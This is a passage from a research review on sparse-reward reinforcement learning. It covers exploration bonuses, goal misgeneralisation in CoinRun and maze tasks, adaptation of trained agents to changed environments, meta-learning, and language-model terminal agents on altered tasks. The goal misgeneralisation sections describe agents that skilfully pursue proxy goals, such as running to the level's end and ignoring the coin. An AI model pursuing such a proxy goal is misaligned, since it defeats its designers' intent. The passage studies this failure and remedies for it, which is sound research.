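Generated levels usually share rules even when they look different, and an agent can use those rules to organise its search. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the map changes in every episode, but the player always needs a table before making a wooden pickaxe. The player earns 1 point on first completing each of a set of achievements in an episode. Zhou and Garg (2023), in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*, treat these achievements as landmarks that exist on every map. Their method, SEA, works as follows:

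1. An ordinary agent plays for 200 million steps, and the algorithm collects the steps that earned a reward.
2. A network learns features for these steps. An achievement earns a reward only once per episode, so two rewards in the same episode must come from different achievements, and the network learns to place them far apart. A clustering algorithm then sorts the rewarded steps into achievements.
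3. The algorithm looks for prerequisites. If one achievement came before another in nearly every episode that included the second, it counts as a prerequisite.
4. New policies learn to reach each achievement. A controller usually picks a target whose prerequisites are complete, but 40% of the time it sends the agent to look for achievements it doesn't yet know.

SEA identified the known achievements almost perfectly, and its map of prerequisites differed from the true one in 11 of 272 entries.

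The ordinary agent had reached 17 of the game's 21 achievements. The other four were making an iron pickaxe, making an iron sword, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond. SEA's average success rate across these four was 49.3% of episodes, compared with 0.15% for an agent with RND and 0% for the other algorithms. It collected a diamond, the hardest achievement, in 4.2% of episodes.

The ordinary agent's zero means little, because Zhou and Garg defined the hard achievements as the ones it could not reach. The comparison with RND is better evidence, since the RND agent trained for a billion steps and SEA used half as many in total. Both agents played an easier version of Crafter in which the character can't lose health.

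SEA also needs intermediate rewards. If Crafter rewarded only the diamond, the ordinary agent would have earned no reward, leaving no rewarded steps to sort into achievements. SEA uses many easy rewards to reach a few hard ones, but it doesn't solve the problem of a single distant reward.

Avalon, a 2022 benchmark of generated 3D worlds, gives many tasks the same sparse reward format and varies the world around the agent. Standard algorithms struggled with the compositional tasks, which require combining several skills. The shared reward gives the agent the same aim everywhere, but the agent still has to discover which skills to combine.

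### Static on a screen

More recent work shows that exploration bonuses can still reward useless novelty. Researchers often illustrate the problem with a noisy television. An agent that earns a bonus for surprise may stay in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next image. Mazes that change in irrelevant ways cause a similar problem, because the agent keeps seeing new things but learns nothing useful from them.

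Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call robust exploration under such noise an open problem. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains a model to predict the next observation and rewards the agent when the predictions improve:

r = expected error before the model's last update − error after it

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, and a second network estimates the first term. The agent gets no lasting bonus for seeing static, because the model never gets better at predicting it. It also gets no bonus for seeing a familiar corridor once the model predicts it well.

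A test of the method used a version of Mountain Car, in which a car has to build momentum to climb out of a valley. The test divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, noise |
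|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in features learned by guessing actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced the performance of the learning progress method the least, but without noise the method was well behind the best ones. Its lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because the standard deviation over five runs was 14.6 points.

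The last row should concern users of RIDE and E3B, because both rely on features learned by predicting which action the agent took. These features are supposed to filter out whatever the agent can't control. Here the agent triggers the noise, so a burst of random numbers helps identify the action, and the features may well have kept the noise for that reason.

These environments stayed the same from one episode to the next, as did a three-room 3D maze that Hou and colleagues used in a similar test. When the maze changes each episode, a prediction model can get better only at predicting what the mazes have in common. Learning progress might therefore guide exploration well in changing mazes, but the experiments did not test this.

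### From exploring in training to succeeding on new levels

Like any other reward, an exploration bonus can help a finished policy on new levels only through what the agent learned in training.

When a generator keeps producing new training levels, an agent's success in training also measures how well it handles new levels from that generator. Cobbe and colleagues consider this a reasonable proxy for a separate test. By this measure, the better bonuses help agents solve new levels as well as train faster. RIDE's agents solved mazes they had never seen, while agents without a bonus did not learn to solve any of the changing mazes.

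A bonus that helps an agent learn a task doesn't necessarily make the learned policy more general. Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran one small test with a genuine change between training and testing. They trained agents in seven-room mazes with four colours for the walls and goals, then tested the best run of each method over 100 episodes with two new colours. RIDE and the plain count bonus both averaged a return of 0.77, RND averaged 0.76 and ICM 0.73. The agent without a bonus, which had never learned the task, scored 0.

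The choice of bonus thus made little difference on the new colours among runs that had learned the task. It had a larger effect on whether runs learned the task at all. Only one of ICM's five runs found the best policy in training, so testing only the best runs hides this effect.

The best evidence that a bonus can teach something more general comes from Habitat, a simulator with realistic 3D scans of building interiors. Henaff and colleagues trained agents in Habitat on exploration bonuses alone and then placed them in buildings they had not seen. Over three runs, agents trained with E3B saw significantly more of these buildings than agents trained with ICM, RND or NovelD. The E3B agents had apparently learned how to search an unfamiliar building, which should help if the building contains a goal. But the experiment measured only how much of each building came into view, so it does not show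 how often such an agent would find a goal and recognise it.

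## What a sparse reward leaves undetermined about the goal

A level generator varies only the features its designer thought to vary. CoinRun's generator builds a new landscape for every level, but always puts the coin at the far right. An agent can learn to cross any of these landscapes without learning that the reward comes from the coin, and if someone then moves the coin, the agent may run straight past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment even though its training reward was correct.

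### Two rewards that training cannot separate

Let R_coin be the reward the designer has in mind, +1 for touching the coin, and let R_end be +1 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels the coin lies at that end, so on every step the agent takes,

R_coin(s, a, s′) = R_end(s, a, s′).

Suppose two designers train the same network with the same random seed, one using R_coin and the other R_end. Both agents take the same first action and receive the same reward, so the algorithm makes the same first update. Every later step matches for the same reason, so the designers finish with identical networks, and training both for longer would not make them differ. The agent's behavior once the coin is moved depends on the algorithm's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

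Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the failure by comparing behaviour. Write π for the agent's policy, and π_coin and π_end for policies that maximise the two rewards:

- in the training levels, π ≈ π_end ≈ π_coin
- in the test levels, π ≈ π_end, but π_end and π_coin differ

This definition is broader, because two rewards can differ on individual steps and still make the same behaviour best. The training data then contain some information that distinguishes the goals, but an agent that pursues the wrong one loses little or no reward.

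### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first explicit demonstration. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident.

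Such accidents are common. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. This was only slightly more often than a script that just alternates at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down, which collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. The script can't dodge monsters, so the trained agent's small lead may come entirely from staying alive longer.

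In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the failure with another learning algorithm. They also tested for it by making the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's average reward.

The agent's network may barely register the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when its choice of next action was uncertain. This improved results, but the agent mostly handed over control at the right-hand wall, too late for the expert to help much. Handing over control at random moments worked better.

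They then trained a second policy on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Given the raw image, this policy called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. Given the first agent's internal features instead, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, usually near ledges. The features apparently contained little information about the coin, which is unsurprising because in training the coin gave the agent no information beyond what the end wall provided.

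Varying the coin's position even a little in training helps a lot. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. Agents ran past the coin less often as this share rose, and random placement just 2% of the time cut these failures to roughly a third. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, with ten training runs per setting. When they spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agents coped with coins anywhere in the test levels.

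The coin positions came in steps of 10% of the level's length, so these agents had seen coins only at 80%, 90% and 100% of the way through. They could have learned to run to the last fifth of the level and look for the coin there, which would have earned full reward in training but failed with a coin in the middle. Instead, they learned the more general policy. Ambiguous training levels therefore make the failure possible but not certain.

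### One bit from a human

Armstrong and colleagues used the same game to test a remedy called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It works in four steps:

1. After ordinary training, the agent explores 50 test levels without rewards, mostly moving right, and stores what it sees in the first 50 steps of each.
2. ACE compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate rewards. Here, one corresponded to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.
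3. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one.
4. The agent trains in the test levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the person's choice | 71.70% |

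Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement because they count only the points above the script, which were 16.20 for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. ACE got the coin 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the standard agent.

Armstrong and his colleagues also stress that the agent received no reward information in the new environment. It received none from the environment itself, but the person's choice supplied the one bit of information that the training levels left out. The unlabelled test levels helped too, by showing the agent that the coin isn't always at the end of the level. A designer who can score such levels could train on them instead, so ACE is most useful where scoring is impossible or expensive. The evidence for ACE comes from one game, and the result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, Armstrong's own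 company.

### Corners, colours and keys

Koch and colleagues produced similar failures in three other tasks.

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a gem | one yellow gem, placed at random | a yellow star and a red gem | went to the yellow star |
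| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The second task has no right answer, because nothing in training indicates whether colour or shape matters. The agents consistently chose by colour, 89% of the time in one set of 102 trials.

In the third task, the agent receives a reward for each chest it opens and none for picking up a key, so the intended goal and "collect keys" do differ on individual steps. But in training there are twice as many chests as keys, so every key opens a chest and the best policy includes collecting them all. In the test there are twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless and fetching them delays the reward, but the agents fetched them anyway. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only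 showed how many keys they were carrying.

A single agent's policy and critic can resolve the ambiguity differently. PPO trains the two together, and the critic estimates the future reward from each situation. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues averaged the CoinRun critic's estimates over 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

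They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy went through it in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined what determines which goal an agent pursues when the reward doesn't settle it. They trained 108 agents in small generated mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, with a reward of +1 on arrival and −0.1 for every other step. Of these, 96 went through a second stage of training with another goal object. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

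The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs not used to compute them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Koch and colleagues found, so a designer can't assume that agents will always favour the same feature. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. When the two goal objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

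### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent can also do badly in a new environment because its skills no longer work there. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world with obstacles. In training, a partner often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, its skills failed and it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far below an agent acting at random.

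Practice in the new conditions helps an agent that has lost its skills, but an agent with the wrong goal needs evidence about what the goal is. The CoinRun agent apparently had the wrong goal. ACE's extra 100,000 steps were only 0.05% of the original 200 million, probably too few to learn the game but enough to redirect an agent that could already play it.

Koch and colleagues also tried to distinguish goal-directed behavior from reactive behavior formally. Their method compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent was heading for a fixed place and one in which it was reacting to its surroundings by simple rules. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. However, they generated these paths with scripts, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable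 in larger environments.

Their definition also requires the agent to receive a low reward in the new environment, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it doesn't formally specify what counts as low. The CoinRun results show why this is awkward, since getting 59% of the coins seems respectable unless you know that the script got 55.50%.

### Is the sparse reward to blame?

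CoinRun's reward is sparse, but the same failure could occur with a dense reward. Suppose the designer had given the agent +1 for every tile by which it reduced its horizontal distance to the coin. In a training level 60 tiles long, with the coin on the last tile, the agent would get +1 for moving from tile 20 to tile 21. A reward for getting closer to the end of the level would also give +1 for that step, and the two rewards would agree on every other step in training, so the argument about the two designers still applies.

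The difference would appear only in a test level, such as one with the coin on tile 30. Stepping from tile 30 to tile 31 would earn −1 under a reward for approaching the coin and +1 under a reward for approaching the end. But the finished policy no longer learns from rewards, so the −1 would not change its behavior. If anything, the dense reward might strengthen the habit of running right, since the agent would earn it for each step in that direction during training.

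None of these CoinRun studies trained agents on such a reward, but Shah and colleagues found the same failure in tasks with frequent rewards. Their sphere-visiting agent received a reward or a penalty at every sphere and could see its past rewards, yet it kept following the bad partner. Part of its training pushed it to predict the partner's position, which may have encouraged it to keep following.

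Their monster task is a cleaner test. An agent in a grid gets +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields were nearly always worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved correctly. Both groups had the same reward, and the longer episodes helped because they included periods without monsters.

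Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They kept the rewards fixed and varied the percentage of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. In two of their three tasks, a mouse gets +1 for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in a corner in one task and on a dish in the other. The third task is a version of keys and chests.

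With ordinary training, the agents in the corner and keys tasks learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. The reward in each task never changed, so the difference between success and failure must come from the levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels have the cheese away from the corner. A policy that is perfect in the other 99% but always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of these rare levels, or 0.01 on average across all training levels. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore stop at this policy. In a new environment where the cheese is never in the corner, the policy could lose almost all of the return. The theorem shows only that this can happen.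 How often it does depends on the algorithm's inductive biases, which is presumably why the tasks had different thresholds.

### Where richer feedback helps

A denser reward can still rule out some wrong goals without any change to the training levels. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 when its fingertip comes within 10 cm of a button, and a red sticker always sits 8 cm to the left of the button. An arm that goes to the sticker earns the same as one that goes to the button, so training can't separate the two goals. If the reward is instead minus the distance to the button in centimetres, the arm gets −8 per step at the sticker and 0 at the button. Training then favours going to the button, and the arm will probably still find it after someone removes the sticker. But a sparse reward with a 1 cm tolerance would separate the goals just as well. To separate them, either kind of reward must differ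 between the two goals on paths that the agent actually takes.

Koch and colleagues also suggest that the agent in keys and chests may have come to value keys partly because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests. An untrained agent will pick up keys more often than it opens chests, since every opening requires a key. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it isn't an argument for dense rewards in general. Adding a bonus for each key would be an obvious way to make this reward denser, but it would directly teach the agent the wrong goal.

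Sparsity has a clearer effect on one remedy, which is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods of this kind. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese lies away from the corner, so these methods select those levels repeatedly. In the corner task, all of them produced agents with the right goal when only 1% of the generated levels distinguished the goals. The most advanced version succeeded in all three tasks even at 0.001%.

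That version computed the best possible return exactly, by solving each level with a separate program. Without such a program, the method has to estimate the best return from the highest one the agent has ever achieved in that level. In the keys-and-chests levels that distinguished the goals, chests were scarce, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. The method then underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible return, and one version that relied on these estimates did worse than ordinary training.

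## Trained agents in changed environments

An agent can have the right goal and still fail after its environment changes. If it keeps learning, it starts from a policy and value estimates fitted to the paths it took in training, and these may be wrong for the paths it now needs. With a dense reward, it could quickly learn whether a new action helps. A sparse reward stays at zero until the agent succeeds again, so how fast it recovers depends on what else it can learn from its failures.

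### Old habits on an altered chain

In the chain of 20 choices described earlier, one wrong action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and 20 right actions in a row earn 1. If an agent that has learned this chain now takes the learned action 95% of the time at each choice, it succeeds in about 36% of episodes.

Then the correct action changes at one of the 20 choices. To succeed, the agent has to follow its habit 19 times and break it once, at the right place:

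0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0189, or about one episode in 53.

If the correct action changes at k of the 20 choices, the probability of success is 0.95^(20−k) × 0.05^k, so each further change divides it by 19. The table shows the average number of episodes until the first success for this agent and for one that takes the learned action 75% of the time.

| Choices that change | Habit followed 95% of the time | Habit followed 75% of the time |
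|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 315 |
| 1 | 53 | 946 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 8,500 |
| 4 | 364,000 | 25,500 |
| 5 | 6.9 million | 77,000 |

A random policy needs 1.05 million episodes in every row. With five changes, the confident agent needs more than six times as many, so confident habits can make the new reward harder to find than acting at random does. If the agent followed its habits 99% of the time, it would be slower than the random policy with only three changes.

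The old knowledge is still useful, though. With five changes, 15 of the 20 learned actions are still correct, and the less confident agent finds the reward about 14 times sooner than the random policy. A designer could make a policy more random for a while after a change, but the best amount of randomness depends on how much has changed, which the designer may not know. Too much randomness makes the agent fail often even when nothing has changed. If it took each learned action with 75% probability, it would succeed on the unchanged chain only about once in 315 episodes.

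The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, that the states stay the same, and that the agent's probabilities don't change until its first success. The last assumption fits the simplest policy-gradient methods, which don't update the policy when every return is zero, but other methods can learn from failed attempts.

A Q-learner, for example, keeps its value estimates from the old chain. When it happens to take the new correct action at a changed choice, it reaches a state it already values, so its estimate for that action rises at once, even though the reward was zero. It can therefore correct the five choices one at a time. As long as the old estimates further along the chain stay intact, each correction takes at most about 53 episodes on average, so all five take fewer than 270. In practice, the repeated failures would lower some of those estimates.

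An agent that understood that an early end means a mistake would need even fewer episodes. It would switch actions wherever the episode ended, so it would need only five failures, apart from random slips. All three agents receive the same reward, but they need 6.9 million, a few hundred, and about five episodes, respectively.

### A broken wheel and a frozen reward predictor

Sometimes an agent receives no reward at all in the changed environment. A rover on another planet, for example, has no external tracking system to measure the position and speed its reward depends on. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tested whether a robot with damaged hardware can adapt without reward.

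Their agent is based on DreamerV3. One part of its world model, the encoder, compresses each observation into an internal state. Another predicts the next internal state, and a third predicts the reward. The method uses them as follows:

1. The agent trains in simulation for 20 million steps with the true rewards, while the simulator varies gravity, friction and other physical properties.
2. Part of the robot fails. The algorithm freezes the encoder and the reward predictor.
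3. The robot keeps acting, and the algorithm updates only the part of the model that predicts what happens next.
4. The policy trains on imagined episodes from the updated model, with rewards from the frozen predictor.

A broken wheel changes how the rover can reach its target but not what counts as reaching it, so the old reward predictor should still be accurate. The agent can then look for a new way to reach the target by simulating attempts with its world model, which takes only computing time. Orsula and colleagues ran 2,048 policy updates for every step the robot took.

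The tests used three simulated robots. A rover's front-right wheel locked, a spacecraft lost three of its 12 thrusters, and the mount holding an electric screwdriver to a robot arm bent by 15 degrees. Each robot had 60 minutes to adapt, with three runs per task.

The original policies failed badly on all three tasks. Agents that adapted with access to the true rewards recovered quickly and nearly matched agents retrained from scratch. Agents that adapted without rewards also improved quickly at first, but never as much, and then got worse, especially in the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. Orsula and colleagues show these results only as curves. They suspect that continued updates to the dynamics shift the model's internal states away from those the reward predictor was trained on, making the predicted rewards unreliable.

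The experiment shows that an agent can recover part of its skill without any new reward, at least for a short time and in simulation. Sparsity could still matter, because a predictor trained on a sparse reward would return zero for most imagined states, and the agent would have to reach the goal in imagination before its policy could improve. Freezing the predictor would also preserve any mistake about the goal, such as the high value the CoinRun critic gave to the end wall instead of the coin.

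### One reward split into many local scores

Another approach is to learn during training which details of a scene are good or bad, and use that knowledge to plan in the new environment. *Zero-shot Policy Learning with Spatial Temporal Reward Decomposition on Contingency-aware Observation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where the player runs to the right past pits and monsters.

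Their agent learns from a fixed collection of mediocre recorded games. Each recording has one reward, given at the end, which is based on how far Mario travelled. A neural network S assigns a score to each small region l of the screen around Mario at each step t, given the action a_t. The scores for a recording have to add up to its reward r:

J = Σ_t Σ_l S(region l at step t, a_t), trained to minimise ½(J − r)².

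Suppose two recordings both end 100 units into the level. In one, Mario walked into a turtle and died. In the other, the recording stopped while he was still alive. The first gets a reward of 100. The second gets 100 plus the average extra distance that longer recordings covered, say 60. Across many recordings, the network fits such differences most consistently by giving a lower score to walking into turtles. That score then applies to a turtle anywhere, including in a level the agent has never seen.

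A second network learns to predict where Mario will be after each action. In the new level, the agent samples many short sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the local scores. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. It needs no reward in the new level and doesn't update either network.

Xu and colleagues trained on one level and tested on another with a different layout and background. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

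| Scores used for planning | Training level | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, one per screen region | 1,359 | 790 |
| Learned, one for the whole area around Mario | 1,258 | 737 |
| Hand-written, +1 for moving or jumping right | 1,041 | 588 |

The learned scores clearly beat the hand-written ones. However, each version kept between 56% and 59% of its training score on the new level, so the better scores seem to have improved the agent on both levels without helping it transfer its skill. The agent also failed to recognise piranha plants as dangerous, because none appeared in the training level.

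In a second task, a simulated robot arm had to get past blocks on a table. With the blocks in three new arrangements, the arm needed between 87 and 113 steps on average with learned scores, and between 102 and 161 with a hand-written reward for moving towards the far side. The hand-written reward did not reward avoiding the blocks, and the arm spent longer stuck against them, much like the agent in the walled pocket.

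The Mario reward is sparse only in that it arrives once per game. It measures how far each attempt got, so two failures rarely receive the same reward. If the reward had been 1 for finishing the level and 0 otherwise, almost every mediocre recording would have scored 0, leaving the network no reward to divide up. The experiment is therefore good evidence on credit assignment but offers little evidence on what to do when successes are too rare to learn from.

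### Guessing which task it is

An agent that knows what kinds of change are possible can learn a lot from a reward of zero. Meta-learning aims to give an agent this knowledge by training it on many related tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one with little experience. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a meta-learning method called PEARL. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, calls PEARL a landmark and a frequent benchmark for other methods.

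PEARL represents a task by a short list of numbers, z, which the policy takes as an input alongside its observation. When the agent faces a new task, it does the following:

1. It draws a value of z at random from the range it learned in training. This is a guess about which task it faces.
2. It acts for a whole episode as if the guess were right.
3. A network takes all the steps and rewards so far and works out which values of z remain plausible.
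4. The agent draws a new z from those and tries again.

Rakelly and colleagues tested a simulated robot that moves in a plane and has to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle. The agent trained on 100 goals and was then tested on 100 others, with a reward only when it came within a fixed distance of the goal, 0.2 in the harder version. It began to adapt after five attempts on average. It ended up with higher returns than an earlier method, MAESN, and used about a million training steps compared with MAESN's roughly 100 million.

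Five attempts is plausible for an agent that checks one place after another. If the semicircle has a radius of 1, it is about 3.1 long, and a goal zone that reaches 0.2 to either side covers about 0.4 of that length. Roughly eight guesses would cover all the possible places, and an agent that tried them in random order would need four or five on average. Each reward of zero rules out one stretch of the semicircle, whereas an agent that didn't know the goal was on the semicircle could rule out only one small patch of the plane.

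The agent has to keep the same guess for a whole episode. Rakelly and colleagues also tried a version in which the guess, z, was always a single best estimate, so only the agent's individual actions were random. Such an agent makes small variations on one route but never sets off in a different direction, and it couldn't solve the task.

Rakelly and colleagues trained the PEARL agent with dense rewards, though, and used sparse rewards only in the test. Training with sparse rewards, they write, would mean "solving many sparse reward tasks from scratch". The result shows that an agent can cope with a sparse reward in a new task after dense rewards have taught it where goals tend to be, but it doesn't show how an agent could learn this from sparse rewards alone.

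Peng, Zhu and Jiao (2021), in *Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant Adaptation*, used the same robot, again with dense rewards in training and sparse rewards in testing. Their method, FLAP, trains one neural network for all tasks but gives each task its own final layer. A second network, the adapter, learns to predict the right final layer from a few recent steps and their rewards. In a new task, the agent replaces its final layer with the adapter's latest prediction after each step. After a fixed number of steps, it keeps the last prediction.

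With five recent steps as input, FLAP did about as well after one attempt as PEARL did after 20 or more, and far better than PEARL did after one. This is surprising because until the robot reaches the goal, every reward is zero and the adapter's input contains nothing about where the goal is. Peng and colleagues found that an adapter without rewards as input performed poorly in another task, which suggests that the rewards normally identify the task. They say that the randomness built into Soft Actor-Critic, on which FLAP is based, may have helped the robot explore, but they did not test this.

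FLAP's main claimed advantage is its performance on tasks very different from those in training, where it achieved up to twice the average return of earlier methods. But those experiments did not use the sparse reward. In the sparse test, the new goals came from the same range as the training goals, so neither PEARL nor FLAP has been shown to find a goal outside that range.

### When the usual command fails

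Language models that work through a computer's command line can do what the third agent on the altered chain did, and reason about why something went wrong. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it. The agents receive a written task, type commands and read the output. A script then checks whether the final result is correct.

They built pairs of tasks with the same instructions and the same check. In the changed version, something the agent would normally rely on no longer works. For example, the agent may have to save a file in a directory that has become read-only, in which case it can restore write access and carry on. An automated system, AGNI, produced the pairs using OpenAI's model GPT-5.5:

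1. The model attempts a task several times.
2. It lists what its successful attempts relied on, such as a particular version of a program.
3. It alters the environment so that one of these assumptions is false.
4. The system keeps the altered task only if the old reference solution now fails, a revised one works, and the model itself can still succeed.

Seven models attempted each task five times. The table gives their success rates on the 140 pairs built from a collection called Endless Terminals.

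| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% |

Singh and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the adaptation gap. It averaged 30.7 percentage points here, and 26.0 and 16.5 points on two other sets of tasks. The 16.5-point gap makes the models look more adaptable than they were, because they also solved fewer of the original tasks in that set, so their success rates had less room to fall. Mistral-Large-3's gap there was only 14.3 points, but its success rate fell by two-thirds. Performance on the original tasks was also a poor guide to adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but trailed it by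 13 points on the changed ones.

AGNI kept only changes that broke a working solution, so these gaps don't measure how often a random change in a computer system would make an agent fail. Its method also favours GPT-5.5, because the test includes only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve.

Telling the agents what had changed, but not how to respond, closed 71.7% of the gap on average. The agents therefore struggled largely to work out what was wrong, though most of them noticed that something was. According to a GPT-5.5-based judge that reviewed each turn, GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 81% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80%. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79% and changed its approach in 78%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55% and 47%. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed, as the confident agent on the altered chain does.

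### Changed tasks or richer rewards

Singh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to see what would help it adapt. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method often used to train language models. At first, the rewards depended only on whether the final result passed the check. Each training set had 8,000 tasks, and none of the test tasks appeared in any training set.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
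|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half original tasks, half changed versions of them | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, and the model states the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Training on ordinary tasks taught the model to do them, but the adaptation gap grew from 29 to 46 points. Replacing half of those tasks with changed versions nearly tripled the model's success on new changed tasks, with the same number of tasks and the same kind of reward. This agrees with the CoinRun experiments, in which more varied levels closed the gap without a change in the reward.

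The last row adds an instruction to label each action, for instance as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Singh and colleagues then tried three sets of extra rewards for using these labelled actions sensibly. Success on changed tasks was 37.9% without the extra rewards, and 38.0%, 38.8% and 25.1% with the three sets.

Denser rewards may still help adaptation. The extra rewards in this experiment depended on the kinds of action the model reported, which need not indicate whether it was getting closer to a solution. Singh and colleagues did not try a reward for real progress through a task. Their comparison of the seven finished models is even weaker evidence about sparse rewards, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. The models also didn't learn from the check during the tests. They adapted by reading error messages and other output, which gave them new information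 after nearly every command.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of games in which the player has to find out the rules and, unlike the terminal agents, the goal as well. The foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, designed each game to be unlike the others and unlike existing video games.

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. The picture may then change. The player isn't told whether the action was a good one, and the only clear sign of success is that the level ends. Language models are told in a short prompt that they are playing a game and should win, but they get no hint of how.

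The designers deliberately kept the reward sparse by rejecting levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. They made an exception for the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. In one game, a random player wins that level about once in 355 attempts. Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed all its levels the first time they played it.

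The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions a good human player needed, h, with the number the agent used, a:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human needed 10 actions and the agent 20, the agent gets 25% for the level. With 50 actions it gets 4%, and the foundation stops its official tests at about that point to save money. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes only a fifteenth of the total. An agent that completed only the first level of every game, with twice as many actions as the human, would score 1.7%.

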